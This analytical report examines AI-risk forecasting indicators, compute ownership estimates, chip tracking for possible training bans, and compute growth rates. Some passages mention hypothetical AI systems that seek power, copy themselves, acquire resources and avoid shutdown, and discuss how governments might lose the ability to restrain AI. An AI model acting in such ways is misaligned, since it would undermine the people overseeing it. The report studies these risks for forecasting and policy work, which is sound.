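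Among questions about events up to 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions about later events, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The table gives average scores for seven of the 23 questions, as percentages of the maximum. A separate group of 11 experts, who were more worried about AI, answered some of the same questions, with four to six experts answering each.

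| Question | Deadline | Eight sceptical forecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, bank accounts, travel or the internet | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
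| Spending on AI compute is high, making AI safe looks hard, and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| AI arms race with no dominant country or company | 2030 | 0.26% | 0.37% |
| The United States legally limits compute capacity | 2050 | 0.13% | not asked |

The top two questions are about "warning shots", harmful incidents that would show people what AI can do before anything worse happens. For the sceptical forecasters, the question about the deadliest incident was almost 50 times as informative as the one about legal limits on compute. Deep learning revenue, the closest thing on the list to a growth-rate indicator, ranked third among the 23 questions.

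### Why eight forecasters cannot settle it

The ranking of the questions is much less certain than the precision of the scores implies. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions in the main survey. The high score for AI systems shutting people out of public life came mostly from one person, whose answers (the fourth row of the earlier table) gave a score of 25 percent of the maximum. Without that person, the average would have been about 0.5 percent instead of 3.55, well below the score for deep learning revenue. The deaths question also ranked first because of one person's strong opinion.

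The forecasters' answers also changed over time. When they spent a minute on deep learning revenue, all of them gave answers that implied a VOI of zero. Two months later, with more time to think, their answers made it one of the most informative questions. Across all the questions about 2030, the correlation between the quick and slower scores was 0.03, or practically no relationship. For the later questions it was 0.99 overall, but between 0.1 and 0.4 for most of them individually. Some wording changed between the rounds, but not enough to explain all of these differences.

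The two sets of questions were also chosen differently, which further weakens the ninefold advantage as evidence for the interview method. Interview questions that had already scored well in the quick round were more likely to be shortlisted, while McCaslin and colleagues chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. They point out that people on those platforms aren't trying to find informative questions. Popular questions about whether AI would make a good film or win at chess scored zero.

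The forecasters also had similar views. In the main survey, none of the eight gave extinction more than a 1 percent chance, and the average was 0.25 percent. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, two of the seven who answered a follow-up survey roughly quadrupled their estimates, one of them from 1 to 4.2 percent. A different eight people, or the same eight a year later, might have produced quite a different ranking.

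### What the scores imply for structural indicators

The low score for compute limits suggests that something can matter for policy without being informative. But few of the 23 questions were about structure, and those combined so many conditions that their scores are hard to interpret.

The arms-race question, for example, could resolve yes in two ways. In one, the American and Chinese governments would each spend at least 0.5 percent of GDP on AI research over two years, their researchers would collaborate half as often, and the two economies would be of similar size. In the other, private investment in AI would reach 0.5 percent of world output and the second most valuable technology company would be worth at least 70 percent as much as the first. The question scored badly because the sceptical forecasters, on average, would not have changed their estimate of extinction risk much if this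 combination happened. Improbability wasn't the reason, since they gave it a 39 percent chance. We can't tell whether they considered competition unimportant or thought that the conditions would have opposite effects.

The worried experts' high score for the 2070 question, 10.19 percent, has the same problem. They gave it a 19 percent chance and would have raised their estimates about fourfold if it came true. The question combined high spending on compute and political neglect with expert agreement that most economically useful AI systems would be dangerous, and that agreement alone could account for the whole score. The expert who suggested the question had also wanted it to cover a competitive world, with more than 20 percent of compute outside the United States and Europe, but the final wording dropped that condition.

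Another interviewee proposed asking whether organisations in the United States and Europe will account for more than 80 percent of the world's spending on compute for machine learning when that spending reaches $1 trillion. This idea came closest to a pure structural indicator, but it did not make the shortlist. Even this question, in its final wording, would also resolve as "yes" if spending never reached $1 trillion in any year before 2050. A forecaster who learned that the answer was "yes" would therefore not know whether compute was concentrated in the West or the AI boom had ended.

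Some evidence supports judging slow variables over long windows. The worried experts' average score was 0.63 percent for questions about 2030 and 5.9 percent for questions about 2050 to 2070, a statistically significant difference. But the later questions covered different subjects, and the sceptical forecasters' averages were much closer, at 1.2 and 1.5 percent.

All these scores concern extinction, the most extreme outcome that a structural indicator might help predict. Compute ownership could be a poor predictor of extinction and still help a good deal in predicting whether governments can restrain developers. In a better test, researchers would ask about one structural variable at a time, over both five and 25 years, and measure its VOI for several outcomes. They would also ask directly for the probability of each outcome if the change doesn't happen. Researchers usually calculate that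 probability from the other three, so a careless answer to any of them affects it.

The chance that c and U both happen cannot exceed the chance that U happens, but McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often broke this rule at first. For example, someone who gives U a 1 percent chance and c a 30 percent chance cannot consistently say that U would have a 5 percent chance if c happened, because 5 percent of 30 percent already makes U at least 1.5 percent likely. The survey software prompted people to revise such answers, but it could not detect answers that were consistent and poorly thought out.

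### What moves sceptics and what moves the worried

All eight forecasters had already taken part in another of the institute's projects, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In an earlier tournament, specialists and superforecasters had barely changed each other's minds during four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The collaboration looked for events that might eventually change their minds.

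In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a project in which 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the typical worried expert 31. From start to end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

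The participants made forecasts on 33 possible "cruxes", which are events, mostly before 2030, that might change their estimates. The sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The worried experts' best cruxes were about alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and progress in alignment research. Popular topics such as the near-term economic effects of AI were weak cruxes. This is in some tension with the later score for deep learning revenue, which came from some of the same sceptics.

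One crux useful to both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make sceptics more worried, because it would confirm arguments they had considered too theoretical. If there were no such finding, worried experts would become less worried, because several more years would have passed without the danger appearing.

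Rosenberg and colleagues used the value of discrimination (VOD) to measure how much a crux is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried expert, the METR question should reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. This reduction of only about 5 percent was the largest the project found.

Sceptics cannot expect their estimates to rise far. Today's forecast has to equal the average of the possible future ones, weighted by how likely each is, so someone at 0.1 percent can give at most a 10 percent chance that their estimate will ever reach 1 percent. If they expected more, today's estimate would be too low. A small expected change therefore does not show that a sceptic is stubborn or that a question is poor.

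The worried group gave a median date of 2045 for when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, and the sceptics gave 2450. An indicator that needs 25 years to move would be of little use to someone who expects the decisive events within 22 years. It could be more useful to the sceptics, who still gave a median probability of 30 percent to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, close to the worried group's 40 percent.

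Percentages of the maximum are not fully comparable between the two groups either. For example, the event that has a 30 percent chance of happening and would double the risk scores 6.7 percent when the initial risk is 10 percent, 3.5 percent when it is 1 percent and 2.4 percent when it is 0.1 percent. Dividing by the entropy of U removes much, but not all, of the effect of a person's starting point.

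There is also a case against relying on a single starting probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. It gives the example of rolling a die when you know that one side has a star and that three others might. The chance of a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. CSET recommends mathematical methods that keep both numbers. An indicator might then narrow the range without moving its midpoint, and a VOI score based on one probability would not reflect that improvement.

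### Prediction and causation

Everything so far concerns prediction. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the events in their trees to cause the outcome, or ask interviewees whether the events did.

A warning shot is evidence that AI is dangerous, which should raise a forecast of the risk, but it may also provoke a response that should lower the forecast. The worried experts thought extinction would be about twice as likely as they currently believed if AI systems shut many people out of public life by 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute published a summary of the study, a reader, Will Aldred, asked why such an incident wouldn't reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting. The institute replied that only a few experts had answered the question about such an incident and that they might not have expected it to provoke a useful response. In the adversarial collaboration,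 worried participants said they would lower their estimates after a series of incidents that killed many people or caused great damage, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

Laws can produce the same confusion. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous or manageable, and a strict law would reduce the risk of catastrophe by a quarter in either case. Governments can partly tell which case they are in, so they are more likely to pass the law if AI is dangerous.

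| | AI is dangerous | AI is manageable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments pass the law | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 15% | 1.5% |

Four in five worlds with the law are dangerous, so the risk in worlds with the law is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 1.5, or 12.3 percent. In worlds without it, the risk is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2, or 5.6 percent. A forecaster's estimate should therefore be more than twice as high if the law passes as if it fails. This doesn't mean the law is harmful, since it reduces the risk wherever governments pass it. The law is a fairly good indicator, at 2.3 percent of the maximum VOI, because its passage is evidence of what governments know.

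Now suppose campaigners persuade every government to pass the law regardless of the danger. The overall risk falls from 8.95 to 8.25 percent, so the campaign is worthwhile. But because dangerous and manageable worlds now both have the law, its passage no longer helps predict the outcome, and its VOI drops to zero. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the economists' term for the tendency of statistical regularities to break down once people use them to control something.

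Some good predictors of an outcome have no effect on it. Rosenberg and colleagues found that a highly informative crux for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The researchers think this is most likely because a change of mind among people whose judgment you trust suggests that those people have learned something new. If an advertising campaign changed the peers' minds, AI would be no safer or more dangerous, and anyone who knew about the campaign should ignore the change.

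A ranking by value of information would put ASML's monopoly near the bottom because it is stable, even though it is a powerful lever. Such a ranking shows what to watch, but a government choosing where to intervene needs evidence about what its intervention would cause.

An indicator can also stop tracking an outcome because the organisations it describes change their behaviour. California's law, for example, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer may avoid it by staying just below that number or by improving its models in ways the law does not count. The number of developers covered by the law could then fall while the number able to build the strongest models stayed the same.

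## Who owns the world's AI computing power

Different parties can own, rent and host the same AI chip. At the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI rents them, and the infrastructure company Crusoe developed the site. The tenant decides what runs on the chips during the contract, the owner decides who gets them when it ends, and the country where they are located can send inspectors.

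According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI's ownership data list rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, and it can list chips under a company that owns them jointly with outside investors. The data also don't include location, so a chip that an American company keeps in Malaysia is counted the same way as one in Texas.

### How analysts estimate the shares

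Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates ownership using information from the sellers. Its *Methodology* for chip ownership starts with Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI compute. Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' estimates. For 2024, those estimates put Microsoft at 21 percent of the revenue, Meta at 11 percent, and Amazon and Google at 8 percent each. Epoch AI then compares the results with each company's capital spending. If Meta had stayed at 11 percent, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of its spending in 2025 than in 2024, which is implausible during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13 percent. It assigns Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips to the companies that designed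 them.

Most of the analysts' figures date from 2024 or early 2025, and only one covers Oracle. Chips are also sold before they are running in data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) counts about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, but only 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had counted some of Oracle's chips twice and inflated the world total by about 5 percent, according to its *Changelog*. An error of that size would make a true share of 71 percent appear to be about 68 percent. For comparison, the five largest owners' share rose by eight points between early 2024 and the end of 2025.

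Analysts can use satellite images and building permits to estimate the computing power of individual data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database relies heavily on cooling equipment, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. An estimate based on the cooling-water flow listed in a permit was almost exactly the same. Dividing a site's power by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips.

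Epoch AI thinks such power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. Some errors are larger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because they mistook one type of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings are harder to estimate because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, and sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss.

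Estimating how much computing power companies rent requires different evidence. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to 1.74 million H100-equivalents by assuming that OpenAI's new chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The main source is a memo in which OpenAI told investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. However, Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025.

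The datasets also depend on one another. To convert a site's power into compute, Epoch AI usually has to infer from its ownership data which chips are inside. Its figure for the chips owned by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, comes from the data-centre database. Agreement between the two datasets is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources.

### Shares by company

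Google owns more AI compute than any other company. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts its share at around 25 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022, and Google's TPUs supply about three quarters of that. Meta has a little over 10 percent. The five largest owners hold 71 percent, which leaves roughly 35 percent for the other three, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

The companies that build the strongest models are mostly not the largest owners of AI computing power. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of how much five of these companies owned and used at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents.

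| Company | Chips owned | Compute used for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 1.58 million |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | about 0.55 million at its two main sites | 0.62 million |
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.74 million |
| Anthropic | almost none | 1.19 million |

Together these five used about 6.1 million, which was 31 percent of all the compute sold. If installation took three months, it was 38 percent of the compute that was running. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, advertising, smaller developers' models and other cloud customers' work.

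Shares of compute use could change much faster than shares of ownership. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and expand a third faster than the total. They would have 40 percent after two and a half years and more than 80 percent after five. If they rented all of it from the same cloud companies, the ownership figures would not change.

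Ownership may also be less stable than it looks. For most of 2025, four cloud companies supplied about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In the quarter to January 2026, it took five companies, including Meta, to supply slightly more than half, and Nvidia said that other customers had led its growth. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old by December. Old purchases therefore do less to keep ownership shares steady than they do in industries with long-lived equipment. If the stock tripled again and the five largest owners bought only half of the additional compute, their share would fall from 71 to 57 percent in a year.

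### Shares by country and by site

Estimates of a country's computing power depend on whether they count the chips inside the country or the chips its companies can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips Chinese companies can use, including those they rent abroad and those smuggled in despite American export controls. It estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is 14 percent of a worldwide total of 20 million, with a range of 9 to 24 percent.

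Smuggling is the hardest part to measure. Epoch AI uses indictments and investigative reporting to estimate how many chips are diverted from legitimate supply chains, and separately estimates how many are sold on the Chinese black market. Every successfully smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so the two estimates can be checked against each other.

The most widely quoted count of individual sites is Epoch AI's from July 2026, which found more than 60 very large data centres in operation or under construction, three of them in China (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Together they had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute.

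That 27 percent measures how much of the world's compute Epoch AI had found, not how concentrated compute was. Epoch AI's database began with 13 American sites and about 15 percent of the world's compute, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it had 86 sites and 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 percent, with a range from 30 to 79. The rise from 15 to 27, 44 and then 46 percent came mainly from analysts looking at more places, not from compute gathering in a few. Gaps in coverage also affect the count of Chinese sites. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that three of the 86 sites were Chinese because open sources on China are poor.

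A better measure of concentration would follow a fixed number of the largest sites. Epoch AI's latest list has 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. These are the five with the most compute.

| Site | Chip owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
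| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

These five have 28 percent of the power on the list. If the list covers 46 percent of the world total and power is roughly proportional to compute, they have about 13 percent of the world's compute, though uncertainty about coverage makes the range 8 to 22 percent. Nobody has published this calculation for earlier years, so there is no trend to report yet. The ranking of sites changes quickly. On Epoch AI's list of record holders, New Carlisle took first place three times between June 2025 and March 2026.

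### What has changed since 2019

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is the best longer record. It uses public information on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, and includes any system with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading one at the time. The table shows its results beside Epoch AI's shorter series on chip owners.

| Share | Earlier | Later |
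|---|---|---|
| Companies' share of AI supercomputer performance | under 40% (2019) | about 80% (2025) |
| United States' share, by location | about 70% (2019) | about 75% (2025) |
| China's share, by location | about 20% (2019) | about 15% (2025) |
| Five largest chip owners' share | 63% (early 2024) | 71% (late 2025) |

The American share barely changed over those six years, while the performance of the leading system grew more than fiftyfold, so the share behaved like a slow variable. China's share is harder to judge. It apparently reached 40 percent in early 2022 before falling again, but Pilz and colleagues don't know whether that peak was real, because their data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and one large system can noticeably change a country's share. They consider the country results fairly reliable because other data show similar results. They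 decline to compare individual companies because they had found about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's.

The shift from public to private ownership is the largest change and the most certain. Companies publish less about their systems than governments do, so the true shift may be even larger. A steady difference in growth is enough to explain it, since the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold. If companies started with 40 percent of the total, six years at those rates would give them about 85 percent. Shares can therefore change greatly within a decade while growth rates stay the same, and a forecaster who knew both rates in 2019 would have done much better than one who assumed constant shares.

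This change also affects governments' ability to monitor AI. The leading system in 2019 was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but by March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Officials now have to ask a company what the largest machines are doing, although public bodies can still rent computing power from the cloud.

### Locating and monitoring hardware

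*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether governments could still restrain advanced AI if they came to see it as unacceptably dangerous. The paper considers an international ban on training runs above a certain amount of compute. Governments would have to move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes training cheaper. They would also have to let rivals verify these measures.

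Such a plan depends on finding the chips. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 of them, which is hard to hide if most of the world's chips are in a few large buildings. Running a finished model may take only a few chips. Barnett argues that governments should intervene before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to monitor far smaller machines and could never prove that every copy was gone.

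Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversal | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | Continued algorithmic progress; release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production |
| Reversible | 4 | AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections |

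These ratings are a reason to check some indicators more often than value of information (VOI) scores like those in *Conditional Trees* would suggest. Such scores measure only the expected reduction in uncertainty, not the harm from discovering a change late. Officials who learn a year late that AI companies have become better lobbyists can still respond, but if a million chips have gone to unknown buyers, they have to find the chips. Early warning is most useful for changes that can be prevented but are hard to undo, such as the spread of hardware. It is less useful for algorithmic progress, which a government could slow only by restricting research.

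The ratings are one researcher's judgments, though, and Barnett accepts that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, so an analyst can track the spread of chips but can't say what level should cause concern. It is also less certain than Barnett implies how concentrated the chips are now. He writes that the "vast majority" of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres, and cites Pilz and colleagues and Epoch AI. But the Pilz dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of capacity, and Epoch AI's still covers only about half. The remaining chips may be in large sites that Epoch AI hasn't covered or in thousands of small ones.

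Barnett notes that enough untracked chips could defeat a ban even if most chips were easy to track. An indicator of whether a ban could work should therefore give the number of chips outside known sites, rather than their share of the total, and compare it with the number needed to train a dangerous model. One percent of the compute sold by the end of 2025 is 200,000 H100-equivalents, as much as the Colossus system had in March 2025. If the total triples and the untracked share stays at 1 percent, the untracked amount also triples.

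Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years at the low end of that range, or about 30 in two years at the high end. Ownership of computing power could therefore stay just as concentrated while that concentration became much less useful to a government that wanted to stop such a model from being trained.

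### When compute shares stop predicting capability

Even if governments can find the chips, it isn't obvious that having more of them will keep some developers ahead. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a frontier developer that increases its spending on training exponentially with a small one that spends the same amount every year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The measure of performance is loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text and falls as compute grows. The gap between the two is

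ΔL = A[(gₐgₕ)^t C₀]^(−α) − A[(gᵢgₐgₕ)^t C₀]^(−α)

The first term is the small developer's loss after t years and the second is the frontier developer's. C₀ is the compute they both start with, gₐ is yearly growth from better algorithms and data, gₕ is growth from better hardware, and gᵢ is the frontier developer's additional growth from rising investment. A and α are constants that describe how loss falls with compute. The gap starts at zero, widens as the frontier developer's compute grows faster, and then closes as both terms shrink towards zero.

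Suppose that shared progress multiplies effective compute by 4 a year, the frontier developer's investment adds another factor of 3, α is 0.15, and loss starts at 1. If the chance of an error at each step of a task is proportional to loss, then the length of task a model can finish at a fixed success rate is roughly inversely proportional to loss.

| Year | Loss, small developer | Loss, frontier developer | Gap in loss | Task length, small developer | Task length, frontier developer |
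|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 8 | 42 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 64 | 1,728 |

By year 10 the frontier developer has 59,000 times as much effective compute. Between years 5 and 10, the gap in loss halves but the frontier developer's lead in task length grows, even though both measures describe the same models.

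Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between the frontier developer and developers with small budgets always closes on any measure with a ceiling, such as a benchmark score that cannot exceed 100 percent. They call these measures "meek" because developers with small budgets eventually catch up. On a measure without a ceiling, and with reasonably regular growth, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Going from 10^25 operations to 10^50 doubles log C, which raises log log C by only a small constant. Most measures without a ceiling grow faster than log log C, and on those the frontier developer keeps its lead.

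In chess, whether more compute helps depends on the opponent. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so more compute is worthless to someone who only wants to beat humans, but it still helps someone who wants to beat other chess programs. Shares of compute would therefore predict who wins contests between programs, but not who wins against humans.

To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to know how much users value additional performance. Benchmark gaps can't show which case holds, because the same data can show the gap in success rates on tasks of a fixed length eventually closing while the gap in the length of tasks that models can complete keeps growing. A widening gap today doesn't distinguish the cases either, since under the model the gap widens at first in both.

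Fogelson and colleagues consider revenue an especially important measure, and prices would be a natural one to check too. If customers for some service stopped paying extra for the strongest model once a cheap one was good enough, there would be a limit to how much performance is useful in that market. If they kept paying the premium through several generations of models, there would be no sign of such a limit. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, with coding and agents driving demand for frontier models. This suggests that many customers still want the best model available, but Epoch AI also thinks demand for open-weight models may be surging, and one quarter is far too short to show whether the premium will last.

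The harm from a dangerous ability may depend on crossing a fixed threshold or on staying ahead of an opponent. Helping a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon seems to depend on a threshold, so developers with small budgets would eventually reach it too. Attacking computers that other AI systems are defending is more like a contest. For each ability, a researcher could measure how many years pass between the first model that has it and the first that has it on a fixed small budget.

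The model leaves out some advantages of large owners. It assumes that all developers share in algorithmic progress, whereas frontier companies keep some of theirs secret. The small developer would therefore take longer to catch up, but it still would on measures with a ceiling, as long as some progress spread. More importantly for ownership, a company with a hundred times as much compute can run about a hundred times as many copies of a model. Fogelson and colleagues leave the economic effects of running more copies for future work. Compute shares could therefore stop predicting how good each developer's best model is but still predict how much work its models do.

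### Concentration of power and alignment

Whether chip ownership gives a company power over others depends largely on contracts. SpaceXAI rents its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Anthropic decides what to run there, but SpaceXAI might be able to refuse a renewal or raise the price. Epoch AI notes that arrangements between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret, so outsiders can't tell how quickly an owner could cut a tenant off or on what grounds. A company's ownership share is best treated as an upper limit on how much computing power it could withhold from others.

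National totals are similarly weak evidence of state power. Epoch AI's "China" category covers private companies as well as the state. Projects supported by governments outside the United States, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI," made up around 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of the chips. Nobody appears to have tested whether a company's or country's share of compute predicts its ability to make decisions that others can't contest. Ownership shares therefore describe one possible source of power, and their link to that ability is an assumption.

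Barnett's proposals also show that two of the target outcomes can conflict. To keep chips easy to track, Barnett suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from the cloud. This would help governments monitor AI, but it would also increase the largest cloud companies' share of computing power, and Barnett lists AI companies' political influence among the obstacles to restraint. A rise in the five largest owners' share could therefore make monitoring easier while worsening the concentration of power.

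The connection with alignment is weaker still. If compute keeps predicting capability, a few owners and their tenants will control the strongest systems, and much will depend on whether those systems are aligned. If small developers catch up, many systems will have similar abilities. Fogelson and colleagues point out that this is alarming if one misaligned system can cause a catastrophe, but may be protective if many aligned systems can defend against a few misaligned ones. Nobody knows which is true, or even the direction of the relationship between ownership and alignment failures.

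A misalignment test that records how often a model misbehaves has a minimum score of zero, so developers may all appear to converge on safety. But the harm from each incident can grow as models become more capable. If the frequency of misbehaviour halved every year while the harm per incident tripled, expected harm would rise by 50% a year. It would be more than seven times as high after five years, even though models would misbehave only 1/32 as often.

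## Growth rates of computing power and the lead times behind them

A quantity that grows fast can still be a good basis for long-range forecasts if its growth rate stays about the same. Training compute, the number of operations developers use to train a model, comes closest to this in AI. Pilz and colleagues report that training compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI's latest estimate for frontier language models is about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of four to six.

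At 4.1-fold a year, training compute grows more than a billionfold in 15 years. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 expected that rate to continue, but compute grew fivefold a year instead. After five years, compute would have grown about 3,100-fold, and the forecast would have been too low by a factor of 2.7. That error would matter to someone planning a data centre, but it is small compared with the total growth.

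This growth can't continue indefinitely, because training runs are growing faster than the supply of chips. The largest run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 30 percent of that speed, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could have done the run in a day, so a 100-day run of that size needs about 1 percent of them. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year while the world's compute grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year and reaches 100 percent in under seven years. A developer with 9 percent of the world's compute, as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, would need all of its compute for a single run in about three years, unless its share rose or its runs took longer.

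### Chip sales and the stock of chips

The growth rate of the chip supply is less settled. Epoch AI estimates that total available computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent range of 2.7 to 4.1. It estimates that the capacity sold each quarter has grown more slowly since the sixfold surge of 2023, at about 2.5-fold a year. In a five-year forecast, the first rate gives 391 times today's level and the second gives 98 times.

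Part of the explanation could be that the stock of all chips sold so far grows at a different rate from yearly sales. In a hypothetical example, sales grow sixfold in one year and 2.5-fold in each of the next two.

| Year | Sales | Growth in sales | Total sold so far | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2 | 6 | 6-fold | 7 | 7-fold |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5-fold | 22 | 3.1-fold |
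| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5-fold | 59.5 | 2.7-fold |

Each year the total grows by a factor of 1 + (that year's sales ÷ the previous total). In year 3 that is 1 + 15/7, or 3.1. New sales increase the total by a large factor because the previous total, mostly chips from before and during the surge, is still small. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total would fall to 2.58-fold in year 5 and 2.53-fold in year 6, approaching the growth rate of sales.

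A slowdown in sales therefore shows up late in the total. If sales stayed at 37.5 in year 5, the industry's output would have stopped growing, but the total would still grow 1.6-fold.

Real figures follow this pattern. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while the amount of new compute was only 2.7 times as large as in 2024. Given a total of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, these figures imply that about 5 million were added in 2024 to an existing stock of fewer than 2 million. The stock therefore grew nearly fourfold in 2024, faster than in 2025.

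But this effect doesn't explain most of the gap between 3.3 and 2.5, because Epoch AI fitted the 3.3-fold trend to quarterly sales too, although it describes the figure as growth in total capacity. The 3.3-fold figure is higher mainly because its trend starts in 2022 and so includes the surge of 2023. An older Epoch AI estimate, which covers only Nvidia's chips and starts in 2019, is 2.3-fold a year.

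Changes in coverage also affect the trend. The data cover Nvidia from 2022, Google from late 2022, and AMD, Huawei and Amazon only from 2024. The table adds up Epoch AI's sales estimates for the third quarter of each year, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Third quarter of | All makers in the data | Growth over the year | Nvidia only | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.07 | | 0.07 | |
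| 2023 | 0.39 | 5.3-fold | 0.34 | 4.6-fold |
| 2024 | 1.36 | 3.5-fold | 0.83 | 2.4-fold |
| 2025 | 3.89 | 2.9-fold | 2.37 | 2.9-fold |

Growth for all makers appears to decline steadily, but Nvidia's fell sharply in 2024 and then partly recovered. The figures for all makers include some companies only from 2024. Epoch AI expects the missing earlier data to have little effect, because these companies accounted for less than 10 percent of production at the start of that year. That share is correct for all chips sold up to then, but Epoch AI fitted the trend to quarterly sales, and these companies supplied about a quarter of the chips sold in the first quarter of 2024. The effect on growth is modest over the full four years but large from 2023 to 2024, when growth was 3.5-fold for all makers and 2.6-fold for Nvidia and Google together.

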